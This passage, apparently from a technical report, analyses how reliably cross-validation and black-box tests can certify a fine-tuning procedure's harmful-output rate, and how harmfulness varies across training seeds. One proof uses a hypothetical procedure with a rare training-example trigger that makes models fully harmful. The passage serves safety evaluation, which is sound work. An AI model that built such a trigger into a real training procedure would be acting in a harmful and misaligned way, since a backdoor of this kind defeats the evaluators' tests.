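For the majority learner, fold scores become less correlated as the number of folds $k$ grows, because the score on a small fold is mostly noise. The common intuition is the opposite, since the training sets overlap more. The variance of the cross-validation estimate can still increase, because it depends on the number of folds as well as their correlation. It is $1+(k-1)\rho$ times what it would be if the tests were independent, where $\rho$ is the correlation between two folds. This is the same design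 effect as for repeated responses to one prompt. A correlation of 0.025 among 1,000 folds multiplies the variance by about 26, while a correlation of 0.64 between two folds multiplies it by 1.64.

### From one rule to all risk minimisers

For the majority learner on large datasets, two folds give the lowest mean squared error, which is still $1 + 2/\pi$, or about 1.64, times that of an independent test set of size $n$. A developer would need about 1,640 examples to match 1,000 fresh test examples.

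Nachum and colleagues extend the result to every procedure that minimises the number of errors on its training data, known as empirical risk minimisation. If such a procedure can choose between at least two different models, there is an input on which two of them disagree. The distribution can then consist of that single input, with a label drawn at random from the two predictions. To minimise its training errors, the procedure must predict the more common label, so it behaves like the majority learner. Cross-validation's worst-case mean squared error is therefore at least of order $\sqrt k/n$. This rules out the $1/n$ rate only if the number of folds $k$ grows with the dataset, as in leave-one-out. With a fixed number of folds, the bound differs from $1/n$ only by a constant factor.

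In the 2025 paper, Nachum and colleagues construct a procedure that does even worse. It switches its prediction each time the number of ones in the training data rises by another $\sqrt m$. The covariance between two folds' scores is about $0.042/m$ regardless of the dataset's size. This is about 17% of the variance of one fold's score, so averaging over any number of folds can reduce the variance by at most a factor of six. The mean squared error is of order $k/n$, the same as for testing on a single fold.

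### Stability gives the wrong ranking

The majority learner becomes less stable as the number of folds falls, because leaving out a larger fold removes more votes. With 1,000 examples, removing half of them changes the prediction about 25% of the time, removing a tenth changes it about 10% of the time, and removing one changes it 1.3% of the time. These frequencies are its average stability coefficients $\beta$. The older hypothesis-stability bounds, if extended from leave-one-out to $k$ folds, allow an error of order $\sqrt\beta$. Two folds are actually the best choice and leave-one-out is the worst, but these bounds rank them the other way round. For leave-one-out the bound has the right order, but for two folds its square exceeds the true mean squared error by a factor of order $n$.

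The ranking is wrong because changing the prediction affects the score less on a large fold. With 500 cases in the fold, either prediction is wrong about half the time, so the score hardly changes, but with only one case, the change turns a right answer into a wrong one.

A 2013 bound by Kumar, Lokshtanov and two co-authors uses a finer coefficient, the mean square of the change in loss minus the change in the model's risk when one example changes. For the majority learner, the bound is of order $1/\sqrt n$ for any number of folds. The bound at most doubles from two folds to leave-one-out, while the true mean squared error at $n = 1{,}000$ rises sixteenfold.

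Kearns and Ron (1997), in *Algorithmic Stability and Sanity-Check Bounds for Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation*, proposed a weaker condition called error stability, which limits how much a model's risk changes when one example is removed but allows its individual predictions to change freely. They used it to prove sanity-check bounds, which show that for a wide class of procedures, including those that minimise training error, the worst-case error of the leave-one-out estimate of risk is not much larger than that of using the training error as the estimate.

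The majority learner is perfectly stable in this sense, because its risk is always 50%. At $n = 1{,}000$, its leave-one-out estimate equals its training error in the 97.5% of datasets without a tie, but the ties make the mean squared error of leave-one-out 26 times as large as that of the training error. Kearns and Ron warn that guarantees for leave-one-out must in general weaken in proportion to a power of $1/\delta$, where $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure, while those for the training error weaken only with the logarithm of $1/\delta$. The majority learner shows why, because the probability that its leave-one-out estimate is off by 50 percentage points falls only as $1/\sqrt n$, far more slowly than an exponential guarantee would require.

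Kearns and Ron also claimed that accurate leave-one-out estimates require error stability. Nachum and colleagues found a mistake in the proof, which does not account for rises and falls in risk that cancel. Their counterexample is the unstable procedure whose cross-validation estimate has no error. When it trains on all the data, it returns a model whose risk equals the share of ones in the dataset, but when it trains on only part of the data, it always predicts 0. Cross-validation trains on part of the data, so it scores the constant prediction 0, and its estimate is also the share of ones.

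They found another mistake in a 2011 paper by Kale, Kumar and Vassilvitskii, which bounds the variance of the k-fold estimate using a coefficient called mean-square stability. The proof holds one fold fixed, averages over part of the training data, and assumes that the model's error on the fixed fold equals its true risk. But if that fold contains hard cases, every model will do badly on it. The proof therefore does not establish the bound, though the bound may still be true.

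### A learner that needs more folds

More folds can also help. The 2025 paper splits the mean squared error of cross-validation into several parts. The main two are the average squared gap between the released model's risk and the mean risk of the fold models, and the covariance between folds. The rest is sampling noise and correction terms, which are small if the risk varies little between training sets. For the majority learner, the gap is zero and the covariance dominates. Nachum and colleagues contrast it with a learner for which the gap dominates.

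This learner must identify a linear function of $d$ variables, with arithmetic modulo a prime $q$. It picks at random among the linear functions that fit all its training examples. Two different linear functions agree on exactly $1/q$ of inputs, so a model is either perfect or wrong on a fraction $1-1/q$ of inputs. The learner almost always finds the right function with somewhat more than $d$ examples, and almost never with clearly fewer.

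Suppose $d = 850$, $q = 101$ and $n = 1{,}000$. In five-fold cross-validation, each model trains on 800 examples and fails, so the estimated error is about 99%. The released model trains on all 1,000 and makes no errors. With ten folds, each model trains on 900 examples, and the estimate is almost certainly right. A similar problem could occur in fine-tuning if a behaviour appeared abruptly when the training set was larger than each fold model's but no larger than the full dataset. Cross-validation would then miss the behaviour however many cases it tested.

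### Coin flips and rare harms

The $\sqrt k/n$ bound depends on a distribution with an error rate of one half. Suppose the label 1 occurs once in 10,000 cases and the dataset has 10,000 examples. The majority label is then 0 for all practical purposes, whichever fold is left out, so all the fold models are identical and the mean squared error is the binomial $p(1-p)/n$ for every $k$. For the learner used in the lower bound, reusing data therefore does not increase the mean squared error at the rates that concern the developer.

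Other procedures might have correlated folds even when harm is rare, but the covariance between two folds cannot exceed the variance of one, which limits how much the correlation can increase the standard deviation. If every fold model responds harmfully to 1 support exchange in 10,000, the estimate from five folds of 2,000 exchanges has a standard deviation of at most 2.2 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 10,000 for independent tests on 10,000 exchanges.

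Fine-tuning also differs from empirical risk minimisation in the theorem's sense, because it reduces a smooth loss on the wording of the training responses and never counts harmful outputs. The nearest counterpart to the coin flips would be a training set in which the assistant answers a certain kind of request half the time and otherwise refuses it, so that a few examples could determine whether the model answers or refuses. The theorem does not show how fine-tuning would behave on such data.

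### Error bars from a single run

The usual standard error for a cross-validation estimate treats the $n$ losses as independent and divides their sample standard deviation by $\sqrt{n}$. For the majority learner with 1,000 examples, this gives about 0.016 for any number of folds, although the true figure for leave-one-out is 0.081. When the two labels are tied, every leave-one-out loss equals 1, so the analyst would report an error rate of 100% with a standard error of zero.

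In 2004 Bengio and Grandvalet showed what a correct formula has to contain. Three numbers determine the variance of the estimate: the variance $a_1$ of a single loss, the covariance $a_2$ of two losses in the same fold, and the covariance $a_3$ of two losses in different folds. With folds of size $m$,

$$\mathrm{Var}\big(\hat R_{\mathrm{CV}}\big) = \frac{1}{n}\,a_1 + \frac{m-1}{n}\,a_2 + \frac{n-m}{n}\,a_3 .$$

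They also proved that no estimator based on a single run of cross-validation is unbiased for this variance under all distributions. The variance formula suggests why. The losses can be used to compute the average square, the average product within folds and the average product between folds. These have expected values $a_1+\mu^2$, $a_2+\mu^2$ and $a_3+\mu^2$, where $\mu$ is the unknown mean loss. A weighted sum of the three is free of $\mu^2$ only if its weights sum to zero, but the weights in the variance formula sum to one.

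Bates and colleagues measured the practical effect of this on simulated datasets of 90 cases and 1,000 features, only four of which affected the outcome. They fitted a penalised logistic regression with ten-fold cross-validation. Over 1,000 datasets, the intervals missed the true error 31% of the time instead of the intended 10%. The usual formula underestimated the variance by a factor of 2.65, so the intervals needed to be about 1.6 times as wide.

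Their remedy is nested cross-validation. It holds out one fold, cross-validates on the rest, and compares the result with the error on the held-out fold. The squared difference, averaged over many splits and corrected for the noise in the held-out fold, estimates the mean squared error of cross-validation. This is consistent with Bengio and Grandvalet, because it uses many more training runs than ordinary cross-validation. The table shows how often nominal 90% intervals missed the risk of the fitted model in several of the simulations. The last two rows differ in whether neighbouring features are correlated.

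| Cases and features | Ordinary intervals | Nested intervals | Relative width of nested intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 20, best possible error 33% | 18% | 8% | 1.23 |
| 200 and 1,000 | 21% | 8% | 1.66 |
| 90 and 1,000, independent features | 28% | 13% | 1.53 |
| 90 and 1,000, correlated features | 30% | 13% | 1.80 |

With ten folds and the 200 random splits that Bates and colleagues used, the algorithm as written trains 20,000 models, which is practical for logistic regression but not for fine-tuning a language model.

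They also explain why cross-validation reveals so little about the error of the particular model being evaluated. In linear regression by least squares with normally distributed noise, the fitted coefficients are independent of the residuals, the differences between the observed and fitted outcomes. For a given set of inputs, the fitted model's true error depends only on its coefficients and the cross-validation estimate depends only on the residuals, so the two are independent. Cross-validating on new outcomes for the same inputs would be just as informative about the original model. In simulations with logistic regression, the estimate and the fitted model's error had a small positive correlation. The theorem does not cover language models, but it shows that cross-validating on a model's own training data need not reveal whether that model turned out better or worse than average.

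### When the usual intervals are valid

A central limit theorem from 2020 gives conditions under which the ordinary interval works. Bayle, Janson and Mackey (2026), in *The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation*, restate the theorem, which they had proved with Pierre Bayle. Its target is the average risk of the $k$ fold models from that run, the same quantity as the risk of Blum and colleagues' random mixture. The condition is that

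$$r = \frac{n\gamma}{\sigma^2}$$

shrinks to zero as the training sets grow. The numerator contains $\gamma$, the coefficient used by Kumar and co-authors. The denominator $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the loss across test cases, after averaging each case's loss over training sets.

The majority learner fails this condition because $\gamma$ is of order $1/\sqrt n$, so $n\gamma$ grows with $n$. The condition is strict for rare harms. If 1 response in 10,000 is harmful, $\sigma^2$ is at most 1 in 10,000, so with 10,000 training examples $\gamma$ must be far below 1 in 100 million. Replacing one training example would then have to change far less than one verdict for every 10,000 harmful responses. Even if $\gamma$ were that small, 10,000 tests would produce only one harmful response on average, so the normal approximation would be poor.

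Developers often use cross-validation to compare two procedures, such as two learning rates. Bayle and colleagues prove that this comparison can fail even when both procedures satisfy the condition separately. Their example compares two versions of the Lasso, a linear regression whose penalty sets some coefficients to exactly zero. The two versions have slightly different penalties. As the data grow, they become almost identical, and the variance $\sigma^2$ of the difference in their losses falls as $1/n^2$. The coefficient $\gamma$ for the difference falls no faster than $1/n^{2.5}$, so $r$ grows at least as fast as $\sqrt n$.

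Simulations confirmed this, using ten coefficients, six of them zero, with ten folds and training sets of 90 to 90,000 cases. The usual variance formula worked for a single version of the Lasso but underestimated the variance of the difference in error between two versions, so the intervals for that difference were too narrow. More data did not solve the problem. It did not arise with ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients without setting them to zero, and it disappeared in a close relative of the Lasso when none of the true coefficients was zero.

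A safe alternative is to compute a 97.5% interval for each procedure and subtract the opposite ends, which gives a valid 95% interval for the difference. The resulting interval can be much wider than necessary because it ignores the strong correlation between the two estimates.

### Does the number of folds affect the variance?

The majority learner suggests using few folds. O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion for a broad class of procedures. They derive an exact formula for the variance by separating two roles of each example: it tests one model and helps to train others. The leading part of the formula is

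$$\mathrm{Var}\big(\hat R_{\mathrm{CV}}\big) \approx \frac{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_T^2 + 2c}{n}.$$

The first term, $\sigma_V^2$, measures how much test cases differ in difficulty, averaged over training sets. The second, $\sigma_T^2$, measures how much training examples differ in their effect on a model's risk, and $c$ is the covariance of the two for the same example. The number of folds, $k$, does not appear in these terms. More overlap between training sets does not raise the leading part of the variance, because each example has the same total weight in training whatever $k$ is. Leave-one-out has the lowest variance in the smaller remaining terms if the leading part does not increase with training set size.

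O'Connell and Speiser tested the formula on a kernel smoother, which predicts by averaging the outcomes of nearby training cases. They simulated 100,000 datasets at each of three sizes from 250 to 1,000. With the next-largest terms included in the formula, the measured variances were between 0.992 and 1.060 times the predictions. At the smallest size, the variance fell steadily from two folds to leave-one-out for squared error and for the Brier score, which is the squared error of a predicted probability. It did not fall steadily for the probability that the model ranks a positive case above a negative one. Five folds had a lower variance than ten on that measure, because cross-validation compares only pairs of cases in the same fold.

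The two results are compatible because the claim that $k$ does not matter assumes that most of the variance comes from the effects of single examples, and the majority learner with coin-flip labels violates that assumption. A single label gives practically no information about whether the average model will predict it correctly, and no training example changes the risk, so $\sigma_V^2$, $\sigma_T^2$ and $c$ are all practically zero. The variance comes instead from combinations of examples, such as those that produce a tie. For the usual choice between five and ten folds, the variance matters little in either case, since the majority learner's root mean squared error stays between 0.022 and 0.024. A better reason to prefer ten is that each fold model trains on more examples.

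The formula also shows when ordinary error bars are too narrow, since they include $\sigma_V^2$ but leave out the training terms $\sigma_T^2 + 2c$. Those terms vanish in large samples if the procedure minimises the same smooth loss the analyst reports, because a small change in the model then has almost no effect on that loss. They generally remain if the analyst reports a different loss. In the simulation with the Brier score, they made up 45% of the leading variance. Developers fine-tune a language model on one loss and evaluate its safety with another, so they cannot assume that the training terms are small when they cross-validate for harmful output.

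## What limited data can show about a training procedure

A developer may want a guarantee that a fine-tuning procedure's average harmful-output rate is below some threshold, but not know how stable the procedure is or how the data are distributed. Luo and Barber prove that, in this case, no test can reliably provide the guarantee unless the developer has enough data for many separate training sets.

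### Certifying a low average risk

Suppose the developer has $N = 12{,}500$ support exchanges and uses five folds, so each model trains on $n = 10{,}000$. The developer wants to certify that the procedure's average risk at that training size, $R_n(\mathcal{A})$, is below a threshold $\tau$ of 1 in 1,000.

Luo and Barber consider black-box tests, in which the tester may run the training procedure any finite number of times, with any seeds, on the real data, parts of it or invented examples. Each run may depend on the results of earlier ones. The tester may examine the fitted models in full but may not look inside the procedure, for example at its source code. Cross-validation is a black-box test, but computing a uniform stability coefficient is not, because it takes the worst case over every possible training example, which could require infinitely many runs.

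A test is valid at error level $\alpha$ if

$$\Pr(\text{certify}) \le \alpha \quad \text{whenever } R_n(\mathcal{A}) \ge \tau,$$

for every procedure and every distribution of the data. Its power is the probability that it certifies a procedure whose average risk really is below the threshold. A tester who ignores the data and certifies at random 5% of the time has a valid test at $\alpha = 0.05$, with a power of 5%.

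For bounded losses, Luo and Barber prove that every valid black-box test satisfies

$$\text{power} \;\le\; \alpha\left(1 + \frac{\tilde\tau - R_n(\mathcal{A})}{R_{\max} - \tilde\tau}\right)^{N/n}, \qquad \tilde\tau = \tau\left(1 + \frac{1/\alpha - 1}{N}\right).$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the highest risk any model could have. For harmful output it is 1, since a model could respond harmfully to everything. In the example, the adjusted threshold $\tilde\tau$ is only 0.15% higher than $\tau$. If the loss has no upper limit, as when it measures financial damage, the power cannot exceed $\alpha$.

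With a 5% error allowance, the bound for a procedure that never produces a harmful response is 5.006%, so the developer could do almost as well by ignoring the data and certifying at random 5% of the time.

### A training example missing from the data

The proof compares the harmless procedure with an unsafe one that the tester can hardly ever tell apart from it. The unsafe procedure returns a model that always responds harmfully if its training set contains one particular support exchange, the trigger. Otherwise it behaves exactly like the harmless procedure. The trigger is an exchange that is very unlikely to appear anywhere in the test, including among the invented examples. Such an exchange exists if there are infinitely many possible examples, because the tester can use only finitely many.

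Now suppose the trigger makes up 1 in 10 million exchanges. A training set of 10,000 exchanges has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing it, so the unsafe procedure has an average risk of 1 in 1,000, and a valid test may certify that procedure at most 5% of the time. But a dataset of 12,500 exchanges has a 99.875% chance of not containing the trigger. When the trigger is absent, every training run produces the same model under both procedures, so the test must certify both with the same probability. The probability of certifying the harmless procedure therefore cannot exceed 5% divided by 0.99875, or 5.006%.

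The five clean folds, with 12,500 harmless responses between them, are good evidence about the five models. But those models were trained on overlapping parts of a single dataset, so they provide little evidence about what other datasets would produce. If the developer certified every procedure that produced five clean folds, the harmless procedure would always pass, but the unsafe one would also pass 99.9% of the time, so the error rate would be 99.9% instead of 5%.

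### One test case per training set

Luo and Barber also give a simple test that nearly reaches the bound. It splits the data into separate batches of $n + 1$ examples, trains a model on $n$ examples from each batch, and evaluates that model on the remaining one. The results are independent, and each is a failure with probability $R_n(\mathcal{A})$, so the number of failures follows a binomial distribution. The calculation is the same as for one finished model, with training sets in place of prompts.

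With 12,500 examples there is only one batch, and even if its single test case passes, a valid test can certify the procedure only by random draw, with a probability of about 5%. Passing every test case is enough to certify the procedure without a random draw once $(1-\tau)^m \le 0.05$, where $m$ is the number of batches. The table applies this condition to a harmless procedure trained on 10,000 examples.

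| Threshold | Highest power with 12,500 examples | Separate training sets for certain approval | Total examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11.9% | 5 | 50,000 |
| 10% | 5.7% | 29 | 290,000 |
| 1% | 5.06% | 299 | 3 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5.006% | 2,995 | 30 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5.0006% | 29,956 | 300 million |

Approval is less certain if the procedure is merely very safe. With 2,995 training sets and an average risk of 1 in 10,000, the chance of a clean result is 74%. The test trains a whole model to get one verdict, but for large datasets no valid black-box test can do much better, even by resampling the data or generating new examples.

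The developer could lower the requirement by asking about a smaller training size. Luo and Barber point out that this increases power but that models trained on less data are likely to be less accurate. This approach is unworkable in the example, because splitting 12,500 exchanges into 2,995 batches leaves only three training examples in each.

Comparisons between two procedures have a similar limit. If one fine-tuning method always produces harmless models and the other always produces harmful ones, a valid test with 12,500 examples can certify the difference at most 12% of the time. Certifying a difference of 1 percentage point 80% of the time requires at least about 280 training sets' worth of data.

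### When a stability assumption helps

Luo and Barber then ask whether the problem becomes easier if the tester may assume that the procedure is stable. They use the $L_q$ coefficients from the k-fold bounds, here for leaving out one training example: $\beta_1$ is the average absolute change in loss and $\beta_2$ the root-mean-square change. For a deterministic procedure, these limit the distance between one model's risk and the procedure's average:

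$$\mathbb{E}\,\big|R(\hat f_n) - R_n(\mathcal{A})\big| \le 2n\beta_1, \qquad \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big(R(\hat f_n) - R_n(\mathcal{A})\big)^2} \le \sqrt n\,\beta_2.$$

The second inequality is the Efron–Stein inequality applied to the model's risk. If $\beta_1$ falls faster than $1/n$, or $\beta_2$ faster than $1/\sqrt n$, the distance between the model's risk and the procedure's average risk shrinks to zero as the dataset grows, so a held-out test of one model also estimates that average.

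For losses between 0 and 1, a weaker stability assumption that allows $\beta_q$ to be as large as $2/n^{1/q}$ leaves the bound on power unchanged. Luo and Barber call this a phase transition because there is no range in which moderate stability makes the problem moderately easier. At $n = 10{,}000$ and $q = 1$, the impossibility result applies if the assumption allows the omission of one example to change 2 verdicts in 10,000.

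For rare harms, the assumption has to be much stronger. The unsafe procedure in the proof is very stable, but its average risk is 1 in 1,000. Omitting an example changes its verdicts only if that example is the trigger, which has a probability of 1 in 10 million, so $\beta_1$ is about $10^{-7}$. A tester who can assume only that $\beta_1$ is at most $10^{-7}$ still cannot certify a harmless procedure more than about 5% of the time. The inequality for $\beta_1$ becomes informative at almost the same point, since $2n\beta_1$ falls below 1 in 1,000 when $\beta_1$ is below $5 \times 10^{-8}$. The transition for a rare harm is therefore near $\tau/n$, not $1/n$.

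### Stability is also hard to certify

The developer might hope to measure stability first and then rely on it. Kim and Barber (2021), in *Black-box tests for algorithmic stability*, prove that this runs into a similar limit. They call a procedure $(\epsilon, \delta)$-stable if omitting one training example changes the prediction for a new case by more than $\epsilon$ with probability at most $\delta$. Let $\delta^*$ be the true probability of such a change. With $N_\ell$ labelled examples and $N_u$ further cases without labels, the power of any valid test of stability is at most

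$$\alpha\left(\frac{1-\delta^*}{1-\delta}\right)^{\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \min\left\{\frac{N_\ell}{n},\; \frac{N_\ell + N_u}{n+1}\right\}.$$

If the developer has only enough labelled data for one training set, $\kappa$ is at most 1. With $\alpha$ and $\delta$ both at 10%, even a perfectly stable procedure has at most an 11% chance of approval. The proof again alters the procedure so that it goes wrong after a rare example. Kim and Barber show that seeing the fitted models in full, or knowing that they are all linear, hardly helps, because the difficulty lies in the procedure that produces them.

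Testing stability would take far more data than testing risk directly. Suppose the prediction is the verdict on a response, and the developer wants to certify that omitting an example changes fewer than 5 verdicts in 100 million. The simplest test uses many separate training sets. It trains two models on each set, one with a given example and one without it, and compares them on one new case. This would need about 60 million training sets, some 20,000 times as many as the 2,995 that certify the risk itself. The developer can still estimate average stability from the data at hand, but without further assumptions the estimate has no guarantee at the full training size.

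Kim and Barber suggest that a weaker property may be easier to test. It concerns only whether one more random example would change models trained on the observed data, not what would happen with other datasets. This weaker property may be enough for some uses of cross-validation, such as constructing prediction intervals.

### From the theorems to language models

Luo and Barber's theorem on risk assumes infinitely many possible training examples. The number of support exchanges below a given length is finite, but this makes little practical difference. *Is Algorithmic Stability Testable?* (Luo and Barber, 2024) extends the limit on stability tests to finite sets of possible examples. A finite set helps only if the tester can train on a large share of it. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words or word fragments, there are $10^{50}$ sequences of length ten, far too many to try. The proof of the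 theorem on risk suggests that it can be extended in a similar way.

Safety prompts come from a separate source, so they may be plentiful even when training data are scarce. With many prompts, the developer can measure each model's risk under $Q$ very precisely, but the limit remains. If the trigger is missing from the training data, every fitted model is harmless on every prompt, and testing more prompts only confirms this. The ratio $N/n$ in the bound then counts only training examples. Similarly, adding unlabelled cases does not change Kim and Barber's $\kappa$ once labelled data are the bottleneck.

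Unlike training examples, random seeds are limited only by the developer's computing budget. To estimate the average risk over seeds for one fixed dataset of 10,000 exchanges, the developer can fine-tune 2,995 times on the same data with fresh seeds and test each model on a fresh prompt. If all the responses are harmless, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence that the average risk is below 1 in 1,000. In their paper on testing stability, Luo and Barber prove a corresponding limit on computation, in which a rare group of bad seeds takes the place of the rare training example. However, new seeds cannot show the effect of an example that the dataset does not contain. Fixing the seed does not help either, because the bound on power also applies to tests that need to be valid only for deterministic procedures.

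The requirement that a test be valid for every procedure is the part of the theorem that applies least well to fine-tuning. The unsafe procedure in the proof produces a completely harmful model because of one exchange among 10,000. Fine-tuning probably does not behave like this, because it normally moves the weights in many small steps and a single exchange influences only a few of them. The theorem therefore does not show that cross-validation gives a wrong answer for fine-tuned models. For a harmless procedure, the cross-validation estimate of zero is exactly right. But the developer cannot be assured of this from black-box runs alone, and some of the assurance has to come from knowledge of how fine-tuning works.

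### Assumptions that would escape the limit

Luo and Barber leave open which mild assumptions would be enough. Some methods rely on strong ones. *Perturbing the Derivative* (2025) bounds excess risk using a single dataset and black-box access to the procedure, but it assumes that training minimises the average of a convex loss, a condition language models do not meet. *Wild refitting for black box prediction* (2025) also refits a black-box procedure a limited number of times, but it addresses the risk of the given fitted model with the training data held fixed, not the procedure's average risk.

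Another option is to analyze the training computation itself. In *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026) use software to calculate a set containing all the weights that training could produce if up to $k$ examples were different. From this set they bound how much the loss could change. This establishes stability only around the observed dataset, so they combine the results for several values of $k$ with a new concentration inequality to get a high-probability bound on how far the procedure's average risk exceeds its average training error. The method does not assume a convex or smooth loss, but the bound is finite only if the software can also bound the loss when all the training examples change.

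Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker applied the method to hate-speech classifiers built on three small language models. They trained only a classification head, a small component that turns the model's internal representation of a text into a label. Luo and Barber propose a similar case for future work, in which a complex black box builds the features and a simple, known procedure learns from them. Training only the head is much easier than fine-tuning all of a model's weights. The calculated set is always an overestimate, and the excess grows with the depth of the network and the length of training, so the bound can become vacuous. Its precision is also limited, because under one of the paper's conditions the bound shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$. For 10,000 examples, that is 0.01 before constants, ten times the threshold of 1 in 1,000.

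A developer can also change the procedure to make it stable. In *Algorithmic stability via ensembling*, Barber and Samworth (2026) analyse methods that average a procedure's output over altered versions of the data. One of these is bagging, which trains many models on random subsets and averages their outputs. For a chat model, a random mixture of the models, like Blum and colleagues' mixture of fold models, averages the probability of harm. If each subset contains a fraction $w$ of the $n$ examples, then for any underlying procedure with outputs between 0 and 1, the average squared change from deleting one example is at most

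$$\frac{1}{4(n-1)}\cdot\frac{w}{1-w}.$$

With 10,000 examples and subsets of half the data, the root-mean-square change is at most 0.005. This is a strong guarantee for a procedure the developer knows nothing about, but it falls only as $1/\sqrt n$, too slowly for stability to help. After multiplying by $\sqrt n$, one collection's risk could still differ from the procedure's average by 0.5. Even if each model were trained on a single example, the limit on the difference would be 0.005, five times the threshold. Barber and Samworth note that a particular collection may be much more stable than the bound guarantees, but showing this would again require knowledge of the underlying procedure.

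The most practical assumption may be a ceiling on how bad any single training run can be. The bound on power is so low because $R_{\max}$ is 1, which allows for a rare run that produces a completely harmful model. If the developer could assume that no run produces a harmful-output rate above 5%, and had enough safety prompts to measure each model precisely, it would need 149 clean training sets instead of 2,995. A ceiling of 1% would reduce the number to 29. The developer would have to base the ceiling on an understanding of fine-tuning or on experience with many similar runs, and set it for the specific prompts in question. A low ceiling is implausible for openly harmful requests, because compliance shifted so much in Cao and colleagues' experiments when only the seed changed.

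## What repeated fine-tuning runs show

To bound how harmful a single run can be, a developer needs results from many runs of the same procedure. Published experiments have repeated fine-tuning only a few times per dataset, mostly with small models. They show how much harmful-output rates vary between runs, but not how much of that variation comes from the training data.

### Five seeds, two models, two datasets

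Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two general instruction datasets, Dolly and Alpaca. They cut Alpaca to the size of Dolly, 14,624 pairs of instructions and answers, so that training took the same number of steps on both. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. They trained each of the four combinations of model and dataset five times with different seeds. Each run lasted five epochs, or passes through the data, and they saved a checkpoint after each epoch, for a total of 100. Another 50 checkpoints came from fine-tuning Llama on answers it had generated itself.

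The harmfulness score is the share of 440 unsafe requests that a checkpoint fulfils, according to an automatic judge. In the most extreme case, Llama fine-tuned on Dolly for four epochs scored 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another.

The gap of 0.09 between 0.73 and 0.82 is, on its own, only moderate evidence that some seeds produce more harmful models. These are the lowest and highest of five scores, in the worst of 20 combinations of model, dataset and epoch. With 440 prompts and a rate near 0.78, the binomial standard error is 0.020. All the models received the same prompts, so if the seed made no difference to the model, only the random choice of words in the responses could separate the scores. That randomness would usually add less than 0.020, because many prompts nearly always get the same verdict. Five independent scores with a standard deviation of 0.020 would have an average range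 of 0.047. Their range would be at least 0.09 about 1% of the time, and at least one of 20 such groups would have a range that large about 20% of the time.

Fraser and colleagues also tested every model at temperature 0, where it always chooses the most likely next word, so that differences between scores should come from training alone. The scores still varied between seeds. At both temperatures, fine-tuning made all four combinations substantially more harmful than the original models. Raising the temperature to 0.7 increased Llama's average score, but the ranges across seeds overlapped so much that a researcher with one fine-tuned model might have concluded the opposite. But temperature 0 may not remove all randomness. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that decisions to refuse still flipped at a mean rate of 7.8% at temperature 0, compared with 19.4% at temperature 1.

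Fraser and colleagues also tested whether harm comes from the content of the data or from the mechanics of fine-tuning. They kept the questions in both datasets, replaced the human-written answers with Llama's own, and fine-tuned Llama on the result with five seeds. Harmfulness was much lower than after training on the original answers. With the Dolly questions, it fell below the starting level after one epoch and ended slightly above it. The content of the answers therefore matters a lot, but replacing every answer is a much bigger change than leaving out a fold.

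In the same experiment on GPT-4o-mini, a closed OpenAI model, the models fine-tuned on Alpaca were instead safer on average than the original. Fraser and colleagues attribute this to safeguards in OpenAI's service. The fine-tuned models' safety scores still varied widely between seeds at both temperatures.

### Noise from prompts and noise from runs

A measured harmful-output rate varies both because the prompts and responses are a sample and because each training run produces a different model. Suppose a developer makes $M$ independent runs and tests each model on $N$ fresh prompts, with one response per prompt. Let $\bar p$ be the procedure's average risk and $\sigma_R^2$ the variance of the models' true risks. By the law of total variance, the average of all the scores has variance

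$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{\sigma_R^2}{M}\Big(1 - \frac1N\Big) + \frac{\bar p(1-\bar p)}{MN}.$$

More prompts shrink the right-hand term, but only more runs shrink the $\sigma_R^2$ term. If all the runs share the same prompts, the sampling noise from differences between prompts shrinks only with $N$. For the risk of one finished model, $\sigma_R^2$ is irrelevant and the binomial formula is enough.

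In Fraser and colleagues' extreme case, which probably overstates the usual spread, a range of 0.09 across five seeds suggests a standard deviation of about 0.039. Removing sampling noise of 0.020 leaves $\sigma_R \approx 0.033$. With one run, increasing the number of prompts from 440 to 10,000 lowers the standard error for the procedure's average only from 0.039 to 0.033. Five runs with 440 prompts each lower it to 0.017, with less than a quarter as many prompts in total.

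Repeating the test on the same prompts does not measure $\sigma_R$ directly, even at temperature 0. Two models with the same true risk can fail on different prompts, so their scores on any finite list will differ by chance. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, gives an unbiased estimator that removes this effect. Let $\varepsilon_i$ be the share of runs that fail on prompt $i$. Then

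$$\hat\sigma_R^2 = \frac{N}{N-1}\left(\mathrm{Var}_{\text{runs}}(\text{score}) - \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^N \varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)\right).$$

The sum is the variance the score would have if failures on different prompts were independent across runs. Any variance above this means that failures tend to occur in the same runs, so some models really are worse than others. With only a few runs, the two variances inside the brackets need the usual small-sample correction.

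Jordan trained an image classifier 60,000 times with different seeds. Test-set accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points, but the estimated standard deviation of the true accuracy was only 0.033 points. The quarter of runs that did best on one half of the test images were 0.02 points better than average on the other half.

Fine-tuning was less predictable. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT, an early language model, 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The true accuracy had an estimated standard deviation of 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger one. True accuracy also varied more when the test data differed from the training data. For classifiers trained on ordinary photographs, the standard deviation was 0.034 points on similar photographs and 0.257 on sketches, and Jordan does not know why. Safety prompts usually differ from fine-tuning data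 too, so safety may vary a lot between runs even if accuracy on the fine-tuning task varies little.

Some differences between runs turn out to be sampling noise. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. They looked for runs that had learned the training data at least as well as another run but behaved better on unrelated questions. The largest such advantage shrank steadily as they added evaluation samples. They varied the schedule, not the seed, but a small evaluation can exaggerate differences between seeds in the same way.

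Outside safety, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated LoRA fine-tuning with only the seed changed and found that training variance was about twice the sampling variance.

### The order of the data and the choice of base model

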